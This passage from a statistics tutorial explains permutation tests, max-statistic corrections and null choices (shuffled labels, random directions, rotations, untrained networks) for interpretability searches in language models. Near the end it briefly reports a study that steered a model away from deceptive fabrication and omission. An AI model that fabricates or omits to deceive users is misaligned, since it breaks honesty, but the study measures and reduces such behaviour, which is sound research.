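The reason for dropping neuron A before judging neuron B is that, by then, the procedure has already declared A significant. Either A is a real finding, in which case it has no place among the chance results, or it is a false positive, in which case the family-wise error has already happened and a second one adds nothing to the rate. (At a threshold of 0.05 the procedure would stop at A in this example, and B and C would fail with it.)

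Dropping one of three neurons makes a visible difference, but dropping a few hundred of 131,072 makes almost none, because the expected maximum barely changes. The step-down version is still never worse, and it needs no new shuffles.

### "Something is there" and "this neuron is real"

A test has weak control of the family-wise error rate if it keeps the rate at 5% when no candidate has an effect. It has strong control if it keeps the rate at 5% whichever candidates have effects. A researcher who wants to name a neuron needs strong control. With only weak control, she could name the wrong neurons far more than 5% of the time in a model that contains some sarcasm neurons.

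A permutation test on the number of passing neurons gives only weak control. Suppose a researcher expects about 6,550 neurons to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance and finds 9,000. She shuffles the labels 999 times, counts the passing neurons each time, and never gets a count as high as 9,000. She can conclude that some neurons in the model are related to the labels, but not that any particular one of the 9,000 is, because most of them probably passed by chance.

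The maximum does better because it still controls false positives when some neurons are strongly related to sarcasm. The idle neurons are those that have nothing to do with the labels, so a false positive occurs only if an idle neuron passes. In every shuffle, the maximum over all neurons is at least as large as the maximum over the idle ones, so the idle neurons' corrected p-values are at least as large as they would be if she had searched the idle neurons alone. The five-step proof applies to that smaller search because it contains no effects, so the chance that any idle neuron passes is at most 5%.

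Brainder reaches the same conclusion through closed testing, a general method from 1976. It allows a researcher to declare a candidate significant if the joint test is significant for every group containing that candidate. For neuron A in the small example, the groups are A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three, with p-values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. For 131,072 neurons there would be more groups than anyone could test. Westfall and Young avoid this by using the maximum as the joint test statistic. The best neuron is also the best in any smaller group that contains it, and a smaller group's null maxima can't be larger than the full group's. So if the test is significant for the full group, it must also be significant for every smaller group containing that neuron.

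Both arguments rely on the assumption that the scores of the idle neurons, under shuffling and in the real data, behave the same whether or not other neurons have real effects. Statisticians call this condition subset pivotality. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) states that the Westfall–Young method always has weak control, and that subset pivotality is sufficient but not necessary for strong control.

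The condition holds for the sarcasm search because a neuron's correlation depends only on its own activations and the labels. It can fail when a candidate's score depends on the other candidates. For example, if a researcher fits one regression on many neurons and scores each neuron by its coefficient, a strong neuron affects the coefficients and error estimates of the others, and shuffling the labels removes that influence. For regressions with more variables than observations, *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) shows that a restricted form of the condition is sufficient for maximum statistics and that it holds approximately in large samples, under stated assumptions. Someone with 200 prompts and a regression on thousands of neurons would be relying on that approximation. Scoring neurons one at a time avoids the problem.

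### A brain scan with 216 relabellings

The 2002 primer came with SnPM, free software for brain-imaging researchers. The SnPM manual includes a complete worked case, *A PET Example*. One person had twelve positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which tracked blood flow in the brain. During every other scan, the person touched thumb to fingers in sequence, twice a second, and during the rest kept the hand still.

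Twelve scans, six of each kind, allow 924 labellings. But the session lasted over two hours, and the person's state of mind may have drifted. The manual's analysis therefore shuffles labels only within each run of four consecutive scans, which leaves 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 labellings. For each labelling, the software computes a score at every voxel and keeps the highest.

The threshold for a family-wise error rate of 5% was 4.98. In the real data, 70 voxels exceeded it, and the highest score was 6.58. Because the test has strong control, the researchers can report each of the 70 voxels as active, and not just conclude that the brain responded somewhere. No p-value in this analysis can be smaller than 1/216, or about 0.0046.

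The score has no known null distribution. Twelve scans give a poor estimate of the noise at any one voxel, so the software averages the noise estimate over neighbouring voxels before dividing by it. Deriving a threshold from a formula would require knowing how that averaging changes the distribution. The permutation test doesn't require this, because the scores for each shuffle are computed with the same averaging. According to the primer, permutation tests with this kind of score can outperform random field theory when there are few scans, and the two give similar results when the assumptions of random field theory hold.

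The manual then runs a second analysis, which groups adjoining voxels that score above 2.5 into clusters and uses the size of the largest cluster as the maximum statistic. The largest cluster in the real data has 561 voxels, and no relabelling produced a larger one, so the p-value is 1/216. But the manual chose 2.5 after trying a couple of values, and it notes that the inference is strictly valid only if the cut-off is fixed beforehand. It suggests choosing the cut-off on another dataset. Another remedy is to try all the cut-offs in every relabelling, so that the null maxima account for the choice.

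### Candidates with different amounts of noise

In many language models, activations grow from one layer to the next. Suppose the researcher scores each neuron by the difference between its average activations on the two groups of prompts, instead of by the correlation. She searches two layers of 4,096 neurons, and activations in the later layer have ten times the standard deviation of those in the earlier one.

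The difference in averages equals 2*s* times the correlation, where *s* is the neuron's standard deviation. For 4,096 neurons the threshold on the correlation is about 0.30, which corresponds to a difference of 0.6 in the early layer, where *s* is 1, and 6 in the late layer, where *s* is 10. The maximum over both layers almost always comes from the late one, so the threshold for the whole search is about 6. An early neuron that separated the sarcastic prompts from the others perfectly, with a correlation of 1, would show a difference of only 2, so no early neuron could pass.

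The test is still valid, with a family-wise error rate of 5%, but it has become a search of the noisier layer. It also loses power because a strong real effect increases a neuron's standard deviation, which makes its shuffled differences larger. A few real sarcasm neurons can therefore raise the threshold for all the others.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as the correlation does, removes the problem in this case. Other statistics need a separate correction, because a probe's accuracy depends on the layer it reads, and a similarity score for two layers can have a high baseline even when nothing links them. For such scores, the researcher can subtract each candidate's average over the labellings, divide by its standard deviation over the same labellings, and then take the maximum of the results. The average and standard deviation should cover all *B* + 1 labellings, including the real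 one. Otherwise the procedure treats the real labelling differently from the shuffled ones, and step 4 of the proof no longer quite holds.

Even standardised scores can have tails of different shapes. The smallest-p-value variant handles this by converting each score into a p-value using that candidate's own null distribution, then taking the smallest p-value in each labelling instead of the largest score. Winkler, Webster and colleagues trace this statistic to Tippett in 1931. The variant changes nothing in the small example because all three neurons have the same null distribution.

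In a large search, the variant fails if the researcher uses too few labellings. If she takes each neuron's p-value from the same 1,000 labellings, the smallest possible value is 0.001. For any given labelling, real or shuffled, about 131 neurons will score higher under it than under any other. Nearly every labelling therefore has a smallest p-value of 0.001, so the labellings tie and the corrected p-value is close to 1 regardless of the data. To resolve p-values down to 0.05/131,072, she would need about 2.6 million labellings.

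The solution is to calculate each neuron's p-value from a formula and use the shuffles only for the distribution of the smallest one. The formula needn't be accurate, because if it gives p-values that are too small, it does so for the shuffled labels as well. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* notes that the Westfall–Young method does not require the individual p-values to have the correct distribution.

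### Bonferroni, the false discovery rate, or the maximum

Bonferroni needs no shuffles, only a valid p-value for each candidate. It is a better choice than the permutation test when the candidates are few or only weakly correlated, when the null distribution is known, or when a reader has only a published p-value and the number of candidates. Holm's version, which *Multiple comparison correction methods for whole-body magnetic resonance imaging* describes as a simple but powerful extension, tests the candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest and relaxes the threshold at each step. It never rejects fewer candidates than Bonferroni, so there is no good reason to prefer the original.

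The permutation test is the better choice when no formula is reliable at the tiny p-values that a search of 131,072 neurons requires, or when candidates overlap heavily. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* proves that, under certain conditions, the method's threshold approaches the one you would set if you knew the true distribution of the data.

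Permutation p-values work poorly in a search of this size if the researcher only wants a list for further study and so controls the false discovery rate. With 999 shuffles, no neuron can have a p-value below 0.001, and the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off reaches 0.001 only if at least 2,622 neurons pass. If 2,000 neurons had the minimum p-value, about 15 times the number expected by chance, the procedure would still declare none of them significant. She should use p-values from a formula, or many more shuffles.

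### Cost and the number of shuffles

The permutation test is fast in the sarcasm search, despite its reputation for being slow. The activations do not depend on the labels, so the researcher runs the model once and saves the activations as a table of 26 million numbers, about 100 megabytes. After she standardises each column, each shuffle takes one multiplication per number. A thousand shuffles take 26 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

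Probes are slower because each one must be refitted to every set of shuffled labels. One probe for each of 32 layers and 1,000 labellings requires 32,000 fits. At a second each, that takes about nine hours, or nearly two days with five-fold cross-validation. The researcher can't reuse the probe fitted to the real labels, because part of its accuracy comes from the fitting, and the shuffled searches must have the same advantage. For linear probes with a ridge penalty (a term that keeps the weights small), most of the calculation depends only on the activations, so the researcher can do it once for all the shuffles.

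When refitting is slow, the number of shuffles matters. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016), in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, compared six ways to speed up the test against a reference of 50,000 shuffles. They used simulated images and scans of 25 people with schizophrenia and 25 without, with 231,259 voxels. For p-values corrected by the maximum, about 500 shuffles gave stable results, and the chance of a different verdict from the reference was well below 1% in the simulations. The mouse-imaging paper, however, describes its own 1,000 shuffles as at the low end of what researchers recommend.

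The number of shuffles needed, *B*, depends on how close the p-value is to the significance threshold. If the true p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 999 shuffles has a standard error of 0.007, so it could easily be 0.04 or 0.06. With 9,999 shuffles the standard error is 0.002. If the true p-value is 0.3, even 99 shuffles are enough to show that it is above 0.05. Phipson and Smyth add that a small *B* never makes the test invalid and only lowers the chance of detecting a real effect. The researcher should still fix *B* in advance, because adding shuffles until the p-value falls below 0.05 is another way of searching for a significant result.

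Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues also test a rule for stopping early that does not have this fault. The researcher chooses a number in advance, say ten, and stops once that many shuffled maxima have reached or exceeded the real maximum. Tests of weak results therefore finish quickly. But the number of shuffles depends only on the top candidate, and the corrected p-values of all the other candidates are calculated from those same shuffles.

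They generally recommend fitting a smooth curve to the upper tail of the null maxima and reading the p-value from the curve. They use the generalised Pareto distribution, which theory suggests for the extreme values of almost any variable, and start with the top quarter of the maxima. With a few hundred shuffles, this can give p-values smaller than 1/(*B* + 1). The maximum needs only one curve, so the fit takes almost no time, and in the schizophrenia data the results were close to the reference with about a hundredth of the shuffles. A p-value from the far end of the curve depends on the curve being accurate beyond the largest null maximum, so it is better to run the extra shuffles when there is time.

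## Choosing the null: what to shuffle, rotate or randomise

The permutation test assumes that the prompts are exchangeable. This is reasonable for 200 unrelated prompts, but most prompt sets contain related ones. Researchers fill in templates, take many tokens from each text, or write a sarcastic and a sincere version of the same sentence. In these cases, unrestricted shuffling produces data that the original procedure would be very unlikely to generate. Restricting the test to shuffles that preserve the structure the researcher built into the data fixes this.

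### Prompts from shared templates

Suppose the 200 prompts come from ten templates, five sarcastic ("Oh great, another ___") and five sincere, with 20 fillings each. Prompts from one template share most of their words, so a neuron that responds to any of those words will be high on all 20. In the extreme case, each neuron's activation is identical across a template's 20 prompts, and the researcher has ten observations instead of 200. By Zhang's formula, the best of 131,072 unrelated neurons will then correlate at about 0.97 with the labels. Free shuffling scatters the labels within each template, as if there were 200 separate observations, and puts the threshold at about 0.35, so the researcher is almost certain to find a "sarcasm neuron" even if none exists.

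She should shuffle the labels by template, so that all 20 prompts of a template always carry the same label. There are only 252 ways to choose five templates out of ten, so with two equal groups the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The null maxima will now be near 0.97 as well. The test is valid but weak, and only adding more templates, not more fillings, will strengthen it.

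If each template has both sarcastic and sincere fillings, she should instead shuffle the labels within each template. With 20 templates, each with five sarcastic and five sincere prompts, there are about 10^48 ways to do this. The SnPM example shuffled labels within runs of four brain scans for the same reason.

### Many tokens from one text

The researcher might record 20 tokens from each of her 200 texts, instead of only the last, and treat them as 4,000 observations. Tokens from one text share a subject and style, so their activations are similar. They also share a label, because the whole text is labelled as sarcastic or not.

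The false positive rate for one neuron unrelated to sarcasm depends on how much of the neuron's variance is shared by all the tokens in a text. The table gives the actual rate when she tests at the 5% level and assumes she has 4,000 independent tokens.

| Share of variance common to a text | True false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 66% |

Even a share of 0.1, which she would hardly notice in the data, makes false positives five times as common as she intended.

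The problem is worse in a search. If 4,000 tokens were independent, the threshold for the best of 131,072 neurons would be a correlation of 0.08, and freely shuffling the tokens gives the same threshold. But if the common share is 0.5, the largest chance correlation is typically about 0.23, and around 15,000 unrelated neurons exceed 0.08.

To fix this, she shuffles the labels among the 200 texts and gives every token in a text that text's new label. The threshold rises to about 0.25. For any one neuron, the p-value is the same as if she had first averaged the 20 tokens in each text, because the label never changes within a text. The two methods can still select different top neurons, because scoring by token favours neurons whose activations vary little within a text.

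### Matched pairs

Many interpretability datasets consist of pairs, such as a sarcastic remark and a sincere one about the same film. Pairing removes differences between films from the comparison, but shuffling labels freely across the dataset puts them back into the null distribution. Suppose each neuron's activations on the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.8. If labels are swapped only within pairs, the best of 131,072 neurons needs a correlation with the label of about 0.15 to pass the 5% threshold. Free shuffling raises that threshold to 0.35, so the researcher will miss every real neuron whose correlation falls between the two.

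She should toss a coin for each pair and swap its two labels if the coin lands heads. This is the same as giving the difference in activation within each pair a random sign. With 100 pairs there are 2^100 possible outcomes. As before, she uses the same tosses for all 131,072 neurons and then takes the maximum.

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) uses a similar coin toss to find which parts of an input matter to a model's prediction. The method replaces each part once with an uninformative substitute and records how much the output drops. If a part doesn't matter, a rise is as likely as a drop, so the number of large rises estimates how many of the large drops are due to chance. The method needs only one substitute for each part, but it guarantees control of the false discovery rate only if the changes are independent.

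Swapping labels within pairs is valid if the two members are interchangeable for any neuron that does not respond to sarcasm. Suppose people wrote the sincere remarks and a language model turned them into sarcastic ones. A neuron that detects machine-written text will pass the test, because its activation follows the labels. No shuffle can separate the two properties when they always occur together, so the researcher needs different prompts.

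### Sequences and circular shifts

Some labels change from token to token, such as a label that marks the words inside quotation marks. Shuffling tokens within a text is not valid here either, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other and so do their labels. If the researcher has many texts of the same length, she can give each text the whole list of labels from another text. With one long recording, she has no other text to take labels from.

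Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, had this problem with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They recorded six people watching three hours of a television series, divided the recording into windows of a few seconds, and ran it through 14 EEG neural networks from five model families. To compare two networks, they measured how similarly each layer of one and each layer of the other represented the windows, and reported the best score.

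Brain activity changes slowly, so any network responds similarly to adjacent windows. Shuffling the windows freely would destroy this smoothness as well as the link between the two networks, making the null maxima too low. Waehner and colleagues instead slide one network's sequence of windows against the other's, which changes their alignment in time but preserves the smoothness of each. A shift of 100 windows pairs window 1 of one network with window 101 of the other, and windows that fall off the end return at the start.

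They apply the same shift to every layer of the second network and then take the maximum over layer pairs, so that the null distribution accounts for the search. The 1,080 ten-second windows allow only 1,079 shifts besides the real alignment, so they compute them all. The p-value therefore involves no random sampling and cannot be smaller than 1/1,080.

All 78 pairs of EEG networks from different families exceeded this null at the 5% level when similarity was measured by the nearest neighbours of each window, and 75 did with a measure of overall geometry. About four would be expected by chance in either case. The shifts mattered more in comparisons between EEG networks and image networks. Similarity between the EEG model FEMBA and the image model DINOv2 rose with FEMBA's size, but the shifted scores rose about as fast. The larger EEG models were apparently more sensitive to the smoothness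 of the recording and no better matched to what was on the screen.

The method assumes that the recording behaves in roughly the same way throughout. If two signals both drift over three hours, they will match better at the real alignment than at a large shift, even if the drifts are unrelated, which can produce a false positive. Very small shifts make the test slightly strict. Moving a smooth signal by one window hardly changes it, so a few of the null maxima will be close to the real one even when the similarity is real.

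Anyone who shifts labels along a text should first remove the opening token. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 language models, and in most of them the first token had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others. A shift that moves a label on to that token can change a neuron's score completely.

### Four nulls and four claims

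Every shuffle so far has tested whether some neuron's activation is related to the labels. Researchers often make stronger claims, which need other nulls. Burns and colleagues warn that some nulls are pointless to test on a neural network because they are always false. For example, an input's effect is never exactly zero, since changing any input changes the output at least slightly. They instead test whether the effect is larger than that of an uninformative substitute. The nulls in the table make the same kind of comparison.

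| Null | What changes in each round | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Labels move between prompts | Some candidate is related to the property |
| Random directions | Random directions replace the chosen one | The chosen direction does better than most others |
| Rotated neuron basis | A random rotation mixes the neurons of each layer | Neurons follow the property more closely than arbitrary axes do |
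| Untrained network | Random weights replace the trained ones | Training produced or strengthened the effect |

For all four nulls, each round records the best score from a full search, and the p-value comes from the same formula as before. A finding can be significant under one null but not under another. Méloux and colleagues list most of these nulls and ask researchers to report which one they used.

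### Shuffled labels

For the sarcasm search, this is the test already described, with any restrictions the prompts require. Rejecting the null means only that the activations contain some information about the labels, which can be true even for an untrained network.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this null to the maximum over an autoencoder's latents. Each latent's score is the difference between its mean activations on two sets of text. Dividing this difference by the latent's standard deviation made the scores larger under random labels than under the real ones, which the paper attributes to noise in the autoencoder's reconstructions. The test is valid with or without this division, as long as the real and shuffled searches use the same score, but it has little power when the score is larger under random labels.

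### Random directions

Suppose the researcher has one direction that she believes represents sarcasm, perhaps the average difference in activation between the sarcastic and sincere members of her pairs. Shuffling the labels would test whether the direction is related to sarcasm at all. To claim that it is special, she has to compare it with other directions, so she draws, say, 999 random ones and scores each in the same way. If she chose the best of 32 layers for her own direction, each random draw consists of one direction from each layer, and she keeps the best of the 32 scores.

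Random directions should be drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so that they favour the directions along which the activations vary most, as a direction computed from real activations does.

Even then, the comparison favours the researcher's direction because she used the labels to find it. She can give the null the same advantage by shuffling the labels and recomputing the direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a proposal for testing claims about how models explain their own answers, recommends both controls. Random directions with matched covariance show whether any typical direction would affect the model's output in the same way. Refitting to shuffled labels shows whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. The paper applies the same estimation and intervention to both kinds of null direction as to the real one.

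For a direction averaged over matched pairs, refitting to shuffled labels means averaging the pair differences again with random signs. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares this null with two others: unrestricted random directions, and random directions within the span of the eight directions along which activations vary most. The randomly signed average most closely follows how the real direction was built, but it can also reproduce that direction. If every pair had the same difference, any signed average would point along that difference or exactly opposite to it, unless the signs cancelled. After rescaling to the original length, about half of the null directions would be identical to the real one. Real pairs differ, so the overlap is only partial, but *SteerCheck* recommends considering it when interpreting the comparison.

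### A rotated neuron basis

The researcher can't claim to have found a sarcasm *neuron* just by showing that the layer represents sarcasm along some direction. If the layer spreads the information evenly over 4,096 neurons, the best neuron will do no better than the best of 4,096 arbitrary axes.

In each round she draws a random rotation and multiplies the layer's activations by it. The rotation gives 4,096 new axes, each a mixture of all the neurons, and keeps the distances between prompts the same. She searches the new axes the same way she searched the neurons and records the best correlation. If the neuron axes are arbitrary, they are one more random draw, and the real maximum should not stand out from the rotated ones. But this null is useless for linear probes with a ridge penalty, because they reach the same accuracy in every rotated basis.

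Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made early use of this idea in language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They tested whether the same neurons appear in five GPT-2 models, each trained from a different random initialisation. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others, using activations on 100 million tokens.

They mixed the neurons of each layer in the other copies with a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and found the mixed axis most correlated with each neuron. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with a mixed axis, averaged over the four other copies. Both terms are maxima over equally many candidates, so the subtraction accounts for the search. Shuffling the tokens would have been almost uninformative. Even if only one token in a hundred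 counted as an independent observation, the largest correlation expected by chance among 98,304 neurons would be below 0.005, so practically every neuron would be significant.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5, and in the small GPT-2, 4.16% did. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold, and the 0.5 cutoff has no error rate attached. They could have estimated one by drawing many random rotations, each time treating one rotation as the real basis and recording the largest excess over all neurons. But the largest excess arising by chance would probably be far below 0.5, because they used many tokens and random mixtures of thousands of neurons are similar to one another.

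The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron in this study separately, so it treats single neurons differently from mixtures of neurons, and it would be surprising if single neurons did no better than arbitrary axes. The residual stream, the activations that one layer passes to the next, has no such step. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that the axes of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions.

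De Varda and colleagues used a more sensitive measure and got a slightly different answer. For each axis of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the best-matching axis of another model, then measured the correlation on the rest. Next, they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the procedure. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones, and it was higher with the native axes in all 12 pairs of models. They found the same pattern when they matched axes to brain scans of people reading and to linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical. An optimised rotation did much better than the native axes.

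The evidence for a small effect is good, though not quite as strong as the p-value of 0.0005 suggests. That is the smallest value their test can give with 12 pairs, and the test treats the pairs as independent even though all of them include Pythia-160M. They drew ten rotations for each comparison, which is too few to test a single pair, since the smallest possible p-value would be 1/11. To check whether training was responsible, they also measured the gap between native and rotated axes in five sizes of Pythia. It averaged 0.003 before training, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end.

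### An untrained network

For a random-weights null, the researcher replaces the model's weights with random ones, runs the same 200 prompts through it, scores all 131,072 neurons against the real labels and records the best score. She then repeats this with fresh random weights. She keeps the real labels so that the null includes any information the words carry about sarcasm. Neurons in different random networks do not correspond to each other, but this does not matter because she compares only the maxima.

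Méloux and colleagues tested probes in this way on three tasks, each with 100 random networks. For the first task, they fitted a probe to each layer of BERT to predict the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation. The probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the probes on the random networks.

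BERT may still learn sentiment, since the trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers and a larger experiment might find it significant. But a researcher who had compared the probes only with guessing would have attributed their accuracy to training, even though probes on the random networks were nearly as accurate.

For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the trained network did best in its middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. The margin over the random networks was much smaller than the margin over always guessing the most common tag. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

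For the third task, they trained probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the final layers they were about 25 standard deviations better than the random ones. But the embeddings alone were already about 100 standard deviations better than guessing, so most of the apparent map of the world is already in the embeddings.

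Méloux and colleagues tested each layer separately. To claim that the *best* layer beats an untrained network, they would need to correct for the number of layers. With 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and multiplying by BERT's 12 layers gives 0.12, so no layer could pass a Bonferroni correction at 5%. Testing the maximum would avoid this problem. They could standardise each layer's accuracy, take the best layer of each network, and compare the trained network's best with the other 100. This would need no new runs, because they already have the accuracy of every layer in every random network.

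The weights can also be randomised in different ways. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried several on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One version was the network before training. In others they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without replacing the embeddings. They trained new sparse autoencoders for each version, so the null included the whole procedure.

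They then had a language model write an explanation for each of 100 latents per autoencoder and tested whether the model could use it to recognise where the latent was active. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained one. A control in which every token received fresh random noise instead of a consistent embedding scored near chance. The random networks probably scored well because they still respond consistently to particular words, and a latent that is active on one word is easy to explain.

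The networks with matched means and variances resembled the trained network more closely than the original untrained network did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. A researcher who uses only the original untrained weights may therefore have a null that is easier to beat than she thinks. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained network, while latents in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Their averages over 100 sampled latents don't show how good the best latent in a dictionary is, and it could still be far better in a trained network. Testing that would require comparing the best latents directly.

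### Circuits against random circuits

A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components in a network, along with the connections between them, that is thought to carry out a particular task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops tests for six published circuits, two built into networks by hand and four found in trained networks.

Three of their tests are strict. The first checks whether the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. The second checks whether the rest of the model has lost all information about the task. The third looks for unnecessary connections, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested. The two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of the circuits found in trained networks, one passed two tests, one passed a single test and two failed all three.

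A more flexible test checks whether the published circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than, say, 90% of random circuits drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits are far from random subnetworks.

But people found those circuits by searching, whereas they drew the random circuits without a search. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 random circuits and reports the best. On average it will beat 99.9% of further random circuits, so it will easily pass a test against them. Testing it on fresh data would not help, since the circuit may really be better than an average random one. Shi and colleagues state that none of their tests searches the space of circuits. To test a claim that the network has a dedicated circuit, a researcher could run the same discovery method on networks with random weights, or on a task with scrambled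 answers, and compare the best circuits found there with the published one.

### Steering and the matched sweep

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to change its output. It is the usual way to show that a direction affects behaviour and isn't only correlated with it. The researcher has to choose a layer and a strength, and normally tries many combinations, for example 160 with 32 layers and five strengths.

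Suppose a researcher searches 160 settings of a direction that has no effect, measuring the rate of sarcastic answers on 100 outputs at each setting. If the true rate is 50%, each measurement has a standard error of five percentage points, and the best of 160 independent measurements will be about 13 points too high. She then tests random directions at that best setting only. Their average gain is zero, and only 2.5% of them gain ten points or more, so her useless direction appears better than nearly all of them.

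She therefore has to try each random direction at all 160 settings and keep its best result. Her own direction's best result must stand out among those maxima. With 99 random directions, she needs almost 1.6 million outputs instead of 16,000. A coarser grid would reduce that number, but she must then use only that grid for her own direction too.

She could also choose the setting on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, which removes the 13 points of luck. The comparison with random directions would still be unfair, because random directions have real effects too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model with a probe's direction and with one random direction, at six strengths. At the two highest strengths, the random direction changed the rate of the target category by −6.6 and −7.8 percentage points. The probe's direction had larger effects, between 18 and 34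 points relative to the random one. The paper notes that a single random direction is a limited control. Another random direction might have worked best in a different layer or at a different strength, and a setting chosen to suit the probe's direction would hide that.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) has one of the more careful sets of controls. It tests directions from contrastive activation addition, which averages the activation differences between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't. Across 109 settings, these directions had a mean effect of 0.124 on held-out data. The controls were random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and random directions scaled to disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the tested directions did. All three had average effects near zero.

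These comparisons use frozen settings, so they show that the directions are special at those settings, but not how well a random direction would do at its own best setting. Scaling each random direction by its side effects also adjusts its strength, but not to find its best setting. With 20 directions in each null, the smallest possible p-value for a single setting is 1/21, or about 0.048.

A researcher can also avoid the problem by averaging over all settings, which needs no correction for choosing the best one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) averages steering results over layers, for both the real direction and random directions of the same size. Such an average will understate the effect of a direction that works in only a few layers.

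No study from 2025 or 2026 on truthfulness, sentiment or persona directions appears to have given every random direction its own full sweep of layers and strengths. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports enough to work out part of what such a sweep would show. It steers a model away from deception with four directions, always in layers 19 to 32 together, so there was no single layer to choose. Its tables give the range of results for six random directions at each strength.

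Without steering, the model's fabrication score was 6.2. Over strengths of −1.5, −1 and −0.5, the lowest score for any of the six random directions was 3.1. The lowest scores for the four deception directions were 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3, so each beat the best random result even when the best strength was also selected for the random directions. The omission score was 49.7 without steering. The lowest random score was 40.2, and the lowest scores for the deception directions ranged from 14.0 to 37.4. The deception directions do seem to be special, but a comparison with six random directions cannot give a p-value below 1/7.

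## Fitting a direction is a search over all directions

Researchers usually compute a direction from data, by training a probe, by subtracting the average activation of one group of prompts from that of another, or by finding the direction along which the activations vary most. Each calculation returns the direction that scores best by some criterion out of all the directions in the layer. It is therefore a search over infinitely many candidates, even though the code contains no loop. A Bonferroni correction would divide 0.05 by infinity, and the formulas for the best of *m* scores require a finite *m*. The best score that arises by chance is still finite, because neighbouring directions have nearly equal scores, and for some searches statisticians have worked out its exact distribution.

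### Pure noise in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose the researcher replaces one layer's activations with random numbers. For each of her 200 prompts, each of the 4,096 neurons gets an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Along any fixed direction of length 1 (its squared weights add up to 1), the standard deviation is also 1. The difference between the averages of the two groups of 100 prompts is due to chance and has a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14. If she draws 131,072 random directions and keeps the one that best separates the two groups, the group averages along it will lie about 4.59 × 0.14 = 0.65 standard deviations apart.

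Now she computes the difference-of-means direction on the same noise.

1. In each neuron, the two group averages differ by chance, and the square of that difference averages 0.02.
2. The list of 4,096 differences is a vector with a squared length of about 4,096 × 0.02 = 82, so its length is about 9.05.
3. The separation of the groups along a direction is the sum, over all neurons, of weight times difference. Among directions of length 1, the sum is largest when the weights are proportional to the differences, and it then equals the length of the vector, 9.05.

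Along the fitted direction, the groups lie nine standard deviations apart, 14 times as far as along the best of 131,072 directions. The correlation with the label is 0.98, and a threshold halfway between the two group averages classifies all 200 prompts correctly. Each weight has the same sign as its neuron's chance difference, so the 4,096 small differences add up instead of cancelling. On 200 fresh prompts, the separation along the same direction will be 0, give or take 0.14 standard deviations.

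Real activations are less extreme because they vary much more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation were spread evenly across 50 directions, the difference-of-means direction would separate the groups by about 1.0 standard deviation on the data used to compute it. That is still more than the best of 131,072 random directions achieves on the noise, and another direction in those 50 dimensions could separate the groups even more.

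### Few dimensions: Hotelling's T-squared

The difference of means gives the largest raw separation, but it ignores the fact that some directions are noisier than others. To find the direction with the strongest evidence, the researcher should maximise the *t*-statistic, which is the separation divided by its standard error. For a direction *w* and two groups of 100 prompts,

*t*² = 50 × (*w*ᵀδ)² / (*w*ᵀ*Sw*)

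where δ is the vector of differences between group averages and *S* is the covariance matrix within groups, a table of how much each neuron varies and how much each pair varies together. The maximum follows in three steps.

1. Rescale the space so that the variation within groups is the same in every direction. This doesn't change any *t*-statistic, because the prompts still project onto the same values.
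2. In the rescaled space the denominator is the same for all directions of length 1, so the best direction points straight along the rescaled difference, as in the noise example.
3. In the original coordinates, the best direction is *S*⁻¹δ, and its squared *t*-statistic is *T*² = 50 × δᵀ*S*⁻¹δ.

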